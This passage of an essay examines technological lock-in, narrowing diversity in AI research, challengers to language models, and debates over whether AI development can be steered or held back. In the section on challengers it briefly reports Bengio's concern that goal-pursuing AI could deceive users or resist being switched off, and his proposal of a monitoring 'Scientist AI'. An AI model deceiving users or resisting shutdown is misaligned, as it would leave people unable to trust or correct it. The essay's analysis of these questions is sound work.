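At first, everyone chooses the option they prefer, so the lead changes as if by coin toss. Once B leads by more than 10 adopters, people who prefer A choose B too, because its extra adopters are worth more to them than the 10 units of taste. From then on, everyone chooses B and its lead keeps growing. One of the two options reaches this point after 121 adopters on average. If each adopter added 2 units instead of 1, people would switch at a lead of more than 5, and lock-in would take 36 adopters on average.

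The option that creates less value can win. Suppose people who prefer A now value it 20 units more than B, while people who prefer B still value it only 10 units more than A. People would gain more in total if everyone used A, but B wins about 34% of the time because enough of its supporters sometimes happen to arrive early.

A small subsidy can decide the outcome at the start but has no effect after lock-in. In the first example, once B leads by 500 adopters, even someone who prefers A would need a subsidy of more than 490 units to choose A. Even an observer who knew everyone's tastes and all the costs couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which people arrived.

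Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at that moment. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those 90 people had adopted it instead.

Economists disagree about how often this kind of lock-in happens. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reports Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis's objection that somebody can usually profit from preventing it. For example, the owner of B could sell it below cost to early adopters and raise the price later. In Arthur's example, the subsidy needed would be about 63 units at the start, but about 380 if 90 people had already adopted A. Puffert replies that buyers and sellers in a new market usually don't know what each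 option will eventually be worth, so lock-in can happen before anyone knows that B is worth subsidizing.

The historical evidence that inferior technologies can become standard is also mixed. Engineers have usually favoured a wider railway gauge than the most common one, which George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts. The QWERTY keyboard is a weaker example, because the rival Dvorak layout may be only 2% to 6% more efficient, if that.

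Fishman and Hancox-Li point to several sources of increasing returns in AI research: the time people have put into software for neural networks, the skills and intuitions researchers have developed, and the excitement that new results attract. Someone who tries a different paradigm has to work without most of these advantages, so each decision to stay with neural networks makes the next one easier. An alternative may therefore perform poorly only because few people have worked on it.

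In image recognition, transformers had overtaken convolutional networks, an older design that looks for patterns in small patches of an image. When researchers added some of the transformers' engineering improvements to convolutional networks, the older design became competitive again on large sets of images. Part of the transformers' lead had therefore come from improvements that either design could use. Both designs are neural networks, though, so the example does not show whether a different paradigm would catch up with similar effort.

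Competition can also discourage firms from maintaining alternatives to the dominant paradigm. If that paradigm reached a limit, every developer would benefit from having another one ready, but whoever had maintained it would have paid the whole cost. Firms tend to invest too little in work with such positive externalities. Klinger and colleagues cite several economic models with this result. In one, by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, firms race to pursue the research lines that will be profitable soonest and neglect those that would be worth more in the long run.

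Arthur's model fits AI poorly in one respect, because its adopters choose once and cannot combine the two technologies, while AI developers release new models every few months and can add a rival's method to their own. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out. A challenger would therefore have a better chance if neural networks stopped improving with scale.

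### Whether AI research has narrowed

Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in by examining the topics researchers study. They downloaded 1.84 million papers that scientists had posted to a public repository by August 2020 and picked out those about AI, using the repository's subject categories and the vocabulary of the abstracts. A statistical model then grouped words that tend to occur together into topics. The researchers removed the uninformative topics, leaving 557.

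They measured diversity in three ways.

- Balance is how evenly the research is spread over topics.
- Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from each other, however few papers each one has.
- Rao–Stirling diversity combines the two. It is roughly the chance that two papers picked at random are on different topics, with more weight for topics that are further apart.

Suppose a field has only two topics, deep learning and symbolic logic, which are as different as topics can be. If each has half the papers, Rao–Stirling diversity is 50%. If deep learning has 90% of the papers, Rao–Stirling diversity falls to 18%. Weitzman diversity stays the same, because both topics still exist.

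Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity followed a smoother path and mostly levelled off earlier. Deep learning at first brought new subjects into the field, so its success did not narrow research straight away.

Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving private companies was less diverse than the rest on all three measures. Companies concentrated on subjects such as online advertising, recommendation systems and computing on GPUs, and did less work on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Among 188 of the most active organisations, companies scored lower than others in all twelve estimates for balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, but only three of these differences were clearly distinguishable from chance. Some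 leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the organisations with the narrowest research.

Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after adjusting for topic and year. Companies may therefore pull other researchers towards their own interests, but the study does not establish that they do. The researchers also acknowledge that some diversity may be worthless, for example when academics keep using an outdated method because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one.

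Lu, Bao and colleagues examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026). They measured how unevenly attention was spread across keywords using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if attention is equal and approaches 1 if a single keyword receives all of it. The coefficient had been flat for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55%, and 54% of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI.

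Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one will need. Their evidence that breakthroughs narrow the variety of ideas is stronger than their evidence that this narrowing hinders later breakthroughs. They measure new ideas crudely, by counting new nouns that spread through the literature, and they say it is too early to draw a definite conclusion about the period since 2022.

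*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) also finds that computer science has narrowed, but more gradually. It measures how much the words and technical terms of randomly paired papers overlap. The papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate from 2015 to 2025, and if anything slightly more slowly after 2021. Language models therefore didn't start the trend. Mathematics and physics showed no similar change, so the narrowing is not a general feature of modern science.

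A narrower field can still change direction quickly. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from almost none before 2021 to about 2,100 in 2025. Both are kinds of neural network, however, so researchers changed what they built more readily than the paradigm they worked in.

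### Today's challengers

Several prominent researchers have founded organisations because they think language models are the wrong basis for more capable or safer AI. Two of them work on world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action. A robot with a good world model could simulate several ways of lifting a glass and choose one that doesn't break it.

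Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, leads AMI Labs. He argues that language models handle words well enough to seem intelligent but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*). AMI Labs trains mainly on visual material. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, announced on 10 March 2026.

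LeCun says the company's prototypes recognise impossible events, such as a ball turning into a cube in mid-air. He also says its systems will be safer and more controllable than language models. Recognising impossible events is some evidence that the prototypes have learned how objects behave, but it is not evidence about whether people could control a system that used this knowledge to pursue goals.

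Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, founded World Labs in 2024 to give AI a better grasp of three-dimensional space. According to Goldman, it has also raised about $1 billion. World Labs makes a narrower case against language models than LeCun does, arguing that text describes where things are only roughly, while a system that designs a room or guides a robot needs exact positions.

Ineffable Intelligence objects to AI learning from people at all. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2025 he and Sutton argued that a system trained on human data will struggle to go far beyond what humans already know. They want AI to learn mostly from its own experience, by acting and observing the results. Sutton's bitter lesson is therefore awkward to use as a defence of language models. They use vast computation, but they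 also depend on human knowledge, which he thinks researchers rely on too much.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, fears that AI systems trained to imitate people and pursue goals may learn to deceive their users or resist being switched off. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. The Scientist AI could also guard a conventional agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

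The challengers have far less money than the leading firms. AMI Labs' first round would pay for about a week of OpenAI's planned compute spending in 2026, which was $50 billion. LawZero began with about $30 million in donations, enough for about five hours. World models may also need more computation than language models, because video contains much more data than text. Goldman reports that one developer, Odyssey, needs an entire Nvidia H200 chip for each person using its model, and a chip can cost $40,000.

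A challenger can, however, show that its approach works without matching an incumbent's budget. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards made for video games, and most of that $50 billion will be spent running or enlarging an established kind of system. But a convincing demonstration might not make the challenger successful. Google and Nvidia are already developing their own world models, and they could apply a rival's discovery with more chips and more customers.

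### Whether the leading firms absorb rival ideas

The spread of reasoning models shows how quickly leading developers can change their methods. Until 2024 they improved language models mainly by training larger networks on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The longer the model worked, the better it did on hard questions in subjects such as mathematics. Within six months most of the leading developers had adopted the method. Alibaba and DeepSeek showed reasoning models in November, Google followed in December, and xAI and Anthropic released theirs in February 2025.

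OpenAI was itself the leading firm, so no outsider forced this change on the incumbents. But improving by trial and reward was central to AlphaGo and to the tradition that Silver and Sutton represent. Language-model developers adopted it as an additional stage of training, while keeping the transformer and pre-training on human text.

One measure of this change is a test designed by critics. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 because he thought AI systems were passing tests by drawing on what they had memorised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its designers chose puzzles that ordinary people can solve but that AI systems would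 not solve just by being made larger, so that progress would require new ideas.

The best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 and above 90% in 2026. The critics were right that the systems of early 2025 lacked something that people have, but developers closed most of the gap by extending those systems. Anyone who concluded that language models could never do well on such puzzles, or that the missing ability would come only from a rival paradigm, was wrong.

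The rise in scores does not show how general the new ability is. Once a test becomes famous, developers can train on many similar puzzles, just as some tuned their models to Chatbot Arena. A model may also solve a puzzle by trying many possible rules, at a cost that would be impractical for other tasks. The coloured grids also do not test whether a system can handle physical objects or keep learning on the job, which are closer to what LeCun and Silver say is missing.

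Absorption weakens Arthur's argument for lock-in, because developers can take a good idea from B without abandoning A. But it also makes a different kind of lock-in harder to detect. If every promising idea is added to the transformer, nobody finds out how well it would have worked on another foundation with similar investment. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that the only way to find out is to make that investment. AMI Labs could provide a partial test. If its systems controlled robots better than language-model systems that cost ten times as much, LeCun's objection would be hard to dismiss.

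An idea may also lose its original purpose when a larger firm adopts it. Reinforcement learning made language models more capable, and customers pay for that. LawZero's main proposal is Scientist AI, a system without goals, whereas the leading firms increasingly sell agents that pursue goals for customers. These firms could use a Scientist AI to monitor their agents if it was cheap to run and seldom blocked useful work, but they would have much less commercial reason to replace the agents with it.

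## The argument that technology cannot be steered

When one frontier developer finds a better method, its rivals adopt it within months, so any single firm may have little effect on the direction of AI development. In an October 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues at the start-up Mechanize go further and argue that no firm or government can choose where that development leads. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the bottom despite any barriers people put in its way. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

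1. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies, which suggests that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. Attempts to prevent a technology fail if it offers large, quick advantages and has no good substitute.
4. AI that can do people's entire jobs is such a technology.
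5. It will therefore come, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

The historical claims about invention and convergence support the general view that technology follows a fixed course. The conclusion about AI depends mainly on the claims about restraint and about what AI offers, so a reader could reject the historical claims and still accept it.

### Older versions of the argument

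In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technologies develop in a fixed sequence, along "one and only one grand avenue of advance" that led from the hand-mill to the steam-mill, then to hydroelectric plants and nuclear power. He gave three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology usually advances in small steps, so nobody experimented with electricity in 1500. Experts can predict in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years.

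Heilbroner explained this order by what a society knows and what it can make. To build their engines, James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed an understanding of steam and also large iron cylinders, cast accurately enough for a piston to fit. An industrial technology requires many trades that can supply such parts, and a society takes a long time to build up the capital for those trades.

He claimed less than Mechanize does. His sequence applies only to societies that want to develop new ways of producing things, and he said his evidence made the idea plausible but did not prove it. He recommended viewing technology's influence over society as what William James had called "soft determinism". He expected computers to bring more technicians and bureaucrats, but could not tell whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits his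 article with renewing the debate among historians of technology.

A fixed sequence does not explain why a society that dislikes the next technology would adopt it. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, attributes this to competition. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a new technology merely opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group uses the technology to become richer or better armed, its neighbours must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, competition eliminates the groups that abstain. Most groups adopt the technology without first losing a war, because their leaders foresee the danger.

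Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Japan lived this way for about two centuries. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded that Japan open to trade, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

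The mechanism works only under certain conditions.

- The technology must help its users gain wealth or win wars.
- Competitors must be able to reach those who abstain. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom.
- Competition must be strong. Dafoe thinks military competition has weakened a great deal in the modern era, although the fear of falling behind an adversary still moves governments.
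- The pattern appears over long periods and across many groups. Historians who study a single decision up close mostly see people choosing.

The Amish, who still live without much modern technology, illustrate the second and third conditions. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by another technological determinist, points out that a feudal neighbour would have conquered the Amish.

AI meets some of these conditions better than guns did in 1600. A foreign developer can sell its model online the day it is released, so a country that abstained would face the pressure within years. But Dafoe's mechanism works only if at least one competitor adopts the technology. If every competitor kept to a common rule, nobody could punish the rest for abstaining. His argument explains why one country's restraint tends not to last. To show that joint restraint must also fail, a determinist has to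 argue that somebody will always cheat or refuse to join.

### Whether inventions follow as soon as they are possible

The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Heilbroner and Barnett et al. both cite, held that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that a discovery made only once needs explaining. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

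These cases are good evidence that a single inventor is replaceable. Suppose five teams work independently on an invention, and each would need ten years on average if it worked alone. If each team's chance of success stays constant over time, the first success comes after two years on average. If one team gives up, the average rises to two and a half years, a delay of six months. If four give up, it rises to ten years, and if a common rule stops all five, the invention does not come at all. Héroult would still have found the aluminium process if Hall had never worked on it, but we cannot infer from this what would have happened if both their countries had banned it.

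Hall and Héroult also lived in societies that wanted cheap aluminium and rewarded inventors with patents. Heilbroner acknowledged that some societies invent much more than others, and that even skilled societies can stop inventing. Two people may invent the same thing independently because their societies gave them similar reasons to try.

Some early inventions were not developed further for centuries. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago mentions a Greek machine of the second century BC that computed astronomical positions. Nobody built anything of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A determinist can answer that these societies lacked some prerequisite, and for steam power that is convincing, since Hero's contemporaries could not have cast Watt's cylinders. But if determinists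 can add prerequisites after the fact, they can explain any delay this way.

Barnett and colleagues identify computing power as a prerequisite for language models. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough of it to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago, a co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, replies that people's choices made language models arrive sooner. Google published the design of the transformer when it could have kept it secret, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted that it would succeed. Drago believes that such choices brought general AI decades closer, though this would be hard to verify.

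Dafoe's answer is that each breakthrough has a window between when it first becomes possible and when it is bound to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that the main ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can try out an idea, so somebody will find it. Suppose the decisive experiment costs $100 million when it first becomes possible, and the cost halves every two years. It will cost about $3 million after ten years and about $100,000 after twenty. A handful of firms could agree not to run the experiment at the original price, but their agreement would not prevent it once thousands of people could afford it.

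On these numbers, choices can shift the date of a breakthrough by ten or perhaps twenty years. But that limit exists only because computing keeps getting cheaper, which depends on a few companies investing enormous sums in chips. A rule that slowed those investments would allow choices to shift the date further.

Prerequisites also don't fully determine the order of inventions. If each invention needs the one before it, there is only one possible order. But if five inventions all need the same earlier one and don't need each other, people can make the five in 120 different orders. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car. Drago likewise sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. Deliberately developing the safer technology first is called differential technological development.

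Dafoe thinks this idea is important but doubts how often anyone can use it. To use it, a person would have to see two feasible next steps and predict where each would lead. Knowing even one feasible next step is worth a fortune, so other people are usually already pursuing it. Few people have ever foreseen a technology's indirect effects.

### Whether separate societies reach the same technologies

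When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both peoples nevertheless had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, cotton cloth, money, the number zero, tax officials and standing armies. They compare this to the eyes of humans and octopuses, which evolved separately but have similar parts.

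They also list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations made independently. It is an awkward example because the peoples of Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on toys, but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one over sixty miles long, and carried their goods along them without carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a wagon. Drago finds that unconvincing, because people can push a wheelbarrow and the Incas loaded llamas without ever harnessing them to carts.

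A determinist might reply that none of the Aztecs' neighbours had carts either, so going without them put nobody at a disadvantage. Dafoe's mechanism predicts this, and wheeled transport did arrive with the Spanish. But in that case the wheel spread through conquest, not through each society discovering it independently. A society without competitors could go without a useful technology until competitors arrived.

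Judging convergence from a list of similarities is also problematic, because anyone can list differences too, such as ocean-going ships, iron and horses, and there is no rule for how many of each would count as the same course. Similar problems can also have several solutions. A footnote in Heilbroner's article quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explode, and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Gilfillan argued that such inventions arrive in clusters, which supports the claim about timing. But the existence of 21 ways to fly contradicts the claim that humanity must develop technologies "in roughly the same way".

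The comparison with AI is also weak because today's developers read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire each other's staff. When most of them released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI, they were following a successful example. Their similar models are therefore poor evidence that each firm would have reached the same method alone, though they show that a firm cannot keep a published idea to itself.

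### Whether restraint must fail

Barnett and colleagues argue that governments may delay or regulate a technology that offers large, quick benefits that nothing else can provide, such as nuclear weapons, but cannot prevent it. People appear to have chosen to limit nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power has substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

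Their essay begins by claiming that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose. Later it makes the much narrower claim that only the decisive technologies are certain to come. Drago objects that nothing could refute the narrower claim. If a technology arrives, a determinist can call it decisive, and if people do without it, the determinist can say it wasn't decisive.

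The objection is only partly right. Barnett and colleagues argue that cloning's competitive advantages would take decades or even centuries to appear, and this reason does not depend on whether anyone has cloned a person. In principle, someone could measure a technology's advantage before knowing whether it was adopted, for example by how much cheaper it is than the next best option and how soon an investment in it pays off. The claim could then be used to make predictions. But Barnett and colleagues do not specify how large the advantage must be or by when the technology must be adopted. They dismiss the absence of human clones because it has lasted only about one generation. By that standard, a 25-year worldwide halt to advanced AI would not count against their claim either, although both supporters and opponents of a halt would think it mattered enormously.

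In their other historical examples, a government tried to control how others used a technology that already existed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but failed to stop the spread of Protestantism. Britain, the leading user of industrial machinery, banned its export, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried and failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. These examples are good evidence that one government cannot contain a useful technology whose designs are easy to copy, but weaker evidence about whether the few parties able to build something new could agree not to.

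A determinist's best reply is that agreements can delay a technology but not prevent it, because they have to hold every year and a single failure is enough to lose control of the technology. If an agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it will probably collapse within 23 years, and it has about a 95% chance of collapsing within a century. This assumes that the chance stays the same, but it might fall if people found a substitute, got better at detecting cheating, or lost interest in the technology. Even if the chance never changes, the average agreement lasts about 33 years.

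### Whether AI leaves anything to choose

Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to illustrate the advantage of full automation. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same is true of nearly every job, so full automation will outcompete tools that only help people, and a country that rejects full automation will soon fall far behind.

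How far a country falls behind by abstaining from AI depends on how much AI speeds up growth. Suppose two countries have equal economies growing by 2% a year, and one adopts AI while the other abstains. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, the adopter's economy will be about 8% larger after one year and more than twice as large after ten. If AI raises growth only to 3%, the gap after ten years will be about 10%. A short pause would therefore leave a fairly small gap in both cases, but a long one would leave a large gap if AI raised growth to 10%. A military advantage, such as the ability to disable an opponent's computers, could matter sooner than any gap in income.

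Drago thinks AI that helps people could compete with AI that replaces them. He expects people who fear for their jobs to pay for tools that keep them employed, and the makers of those tools to learn from their many customers. His company sells such a tool, so he has a commercial interest in his argument, as Mechanize has in its own. He also admits that he cannot guarantee success, and that demand would shrink if many of these customers lost their incomes. The room-cleaning example raises another problem for his argument, because work done with a tool that needs a person can never cost less than that person's time.

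Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation is inevitable, people could still influence when it comes, in what form and on what terms. *Water Above the Ocean* compares this to the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to keep its colonies forever, so the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, whereas in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. How independence came mattered most to the people living in these countries.

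### Rare events and better coordination

Individual decisions may change the course of technology, contrary to the determinist view that small disturbances cancel out over time. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. If either man had decided otherwise, the resulting war might have set technology back by generations and changed which societies were left to develop it. If a few decisions like these matter so much, the uncertainty they create grows over time.

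The determinist can answer that societies recover from most shocks. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war course within a decade of their devastation in the Second World War. Petrov and Arkhipov also did not change what anyone knew how to build. This reply is fair for shocks that leave the world's knowledge and institutions largely intact, but a full nuclear war might not have done so, and an accident with very powerful AI might not either. Dafoe himself does not think that long-run pressures make individuals unimportant. He said he joined DeepMind partly because a great deal depends, at decisive moments, on the ideas and character of the people in the room.

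Another objection is that if people have rarely managed to hold back a decisive technology, that may be because they lacked the means to make and enforce agreements, and those means can improve. States that once had no way to inspect each other's arsenals later acquired satellites. AI might also make it easier to find terms that rivals would accept or to detect violations.

The usual reply is that building institutions to steer AI will take too long. Governments took decades to build their current institutions, and developers may build AI that can do most jobs much sooner than that. This is a strong objection to waiting for a world government, but a weaker one to a narrow agreement among a few countries and firms, which would need to cover only the largest AI projects and the chips they use. Nobody has yet shown that such an agreement would hold.

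Expectations also affect whether people can coordinate. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that believing AI will inevitably transform society creates pressure to get there first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms facing the same danger may both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. Persuading everyone that nobody can slow down could therefore help make it true. Citizens, too, have little reason to take part in a decision they think has already been made. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars of science and technology widely recognize an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism.

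Dafoe defends the determinist on this point, arguing that someone who wants to change history needs an accurate idea of what is possible and could otherwise waste a lifetime on efforts that competition cancels out. Whether believing in inevitability does harm therefore depends largely on whether the belief is true.

### From "it will come" to "hastening it is blameless"

Drago calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before people were born who would be saved. He says the view frees people who build harmful technologies from blame. Barnett and colleagues do not say this themselves, but argue separately that full automation is desirable because it will bring abundance and cures that could greatly lengthen lives, and conclude that people should hasten it. They spend most of the essay on inevitability and only a few sentences on why the result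 would be good.

The essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Drago considers this inconsistent, since nobody needs to work for an outcome that is certain. He notes that Marx called revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. Drago's objection fails if the outcome is certain but its timing is not, because people can still work to bring it about sooner. But Mechanize cannot then treat efforts to slow AI as pointless, because if hiring engineers speeds up full automation, persuading them to work elsewhere delays it.

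The pay of leading researchers may indicate how hard they are to replace. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another $500 million after he refused. Such sums suggest that a firm cannot easily replace him, but they do not show that the whole field would slow down without him, because Meta may have wanted to keep him from a competitor.

Being replaceable reduces an engineer's credit as much as their blame. Suppose an engineer's work at Mechanize doesn't change when full automation arrives, because somebody else would have done it. Then the engineer causes none of the harm, but also saves none of the lives that earlier cures would save, and so loses the main reason for taking the job. If the work does bring automation forward by a month, the engineer shares responsibility for everything that results from that.

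Judging people only by the difference they make can also lead to odd results. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are each about to sell voice copiers to a gang of fraudsters that needs only one supplier. Each firm can truthfully say that its refusal would change nothing, because the other would sell anyway. On this reasoning neither is to blame for the fraud, even though it could not have happened without at least one of them. Most people would blame both. Drago takes this view when he compares "the incentives made me do it" to the excuse of following orders.

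Even someone who judges actions purely by their consequences still has to consider how fast AI should be developed. *Water Above the Ocean* acknowledges that slowing AI does harm, and predicts that delays to self-driving cars, for example, will lead to deaths. It also argues that speeding up raises every risk of the transition because society has less time to prepare. Those who want to go faster should therefore show that the benefits justify the added risk.

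A rough calculation of whether delaying advanced AI would save lives does not depend on whether AI is inevitable. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A six-month delay would then cause 30 million deaths. But if those six months of preparation lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than about 0.4 percentage points, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, even leaving out future generations. Someone who believes the extra time would not reduce the danger should prefer to hurry.

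Preparation matters for incomes too. Drago quotes Barnett's estimate from earlier in 2025 of roughly a one in three chance that wages would fall below what people need to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has since argued that most people would still live well, because governments already redistribute a great deal of money through taxes and welfare. Drago replies that governments funded by oil or minerals have often neglected their people, because they did not depend on their citizens' work. If he is right, people would have more power to secure a share of the wealth before full automation than after it, so they have reason to care when it happens even if they cannot prevent it.

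## Past attempts to stop, delay or redirect technologies

Barnett and colleagues claim that nobody can prevent a technology that offers large, quick advantages and has no good substitute. Governments, scientists and companies have often tried to hold a technology back, and those attempts are a test of this claim. An attempt that fails to stop a technology may still change when it arrives, what form it takes or on what terms people use it.

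### Two controls that leaked

In the late 18th century Britain had the best spinning machines in the world and tried to keep them from leaving the country. Parliament had already banned the export of a stocking-making machine in the 1690s. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later laws that covered textile machinery and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery. Until 1824 skilled workers could not legally go abroad to practise their trades. But machine makers wanted foreign customers, and workers could earn more overseas. Samuel Slater memorised the designs of spinning machinery as an apprentice, left for the United States in 1789, and built cotton mills there.

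In August 1843, William Gladstone, then in charge of trade policy, asked Parliament to repeal the ban on exporting machinery. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he explained that smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. Customs officers could seize only the pieces they found. These were useless to anyone else, so the owners bought them back for almost nothing and exported them. Foreign manufacturers who depended on smuggling had paid about 50% more for machinery than their British rivals. Supporters of the ban had estimated that machinery made up no more than 5% of the finished goods' value, so the higher price added at most 2.5% to a foreign rival's costs.

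The ban also encouraged foreigners to build their own machines, as the politician Joseph Hume had warned Parliament in 1826 (Hansard). Belgian machine makers exported machinery worth £69,000 in 1834 and an average of £146,000 a year in the five years before repeal. Gladstone and Hume wanted the law repealed and had reason to stress its failures, but Jeremy reached a similar conclusion from the government's files. The ban changed the terms on which foreigners got the machines and perhaps delayed them by a few years.

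But foreigners did not always adopt the machines once they could get them. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2014) found that French cotton spinners knew about mechanised spinning and could obtain the machines, but adopted them slowly. French machine-spun yarn cost twice as much as British yarn, so few firms could make money from it. Then Napoleon tried to close Europe's ports to British goods. His blockade raised the cost of British imports much more in northern France than in the south, and the regions with more protection from British competition expanded mechanised spinning more. They still had larger and more productive spinning industries 30 years later. Juhász concludes that adoption was "far from inevitable". Britain's cheap yarn seems to have delayed French mechanised spinning more than Britain's export ban did, though a determinist can answer that France did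 adopt it in the end.

The American government tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1993 it also promoted the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls to which officials would have held a spare key. But software companies wanted to sell abroad, and customers did not want encryption that a government could unlock. The export limits were also hard to enforce, because programmers could send code across a border in seconds or print it in a book. The Clipper chip was defunct by 1996, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits.

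Barnett and colleagues say the Clipper chip and the export rules on encryption collapsed within five years. That is right for the chip, but the export rules lasted longer. For most of the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners weaker versions of their products, often with keys only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in about eight days. In 2015, security researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption. The controls weakened the encryption many people used for years, though they did not stop strong encryption from spreading.

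### Three cases of restraint

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning to produce a child, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. People have so far kept the technology from existing, but the incentive to develop it was weak. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so early attempts with humans would have meant many miscarriages and probably some very sick children. Infertile couples already had other treatments. The United States has no federal ban, and nobody is known to have cloned a person there either, which suggests that the bans were not the only restraint.

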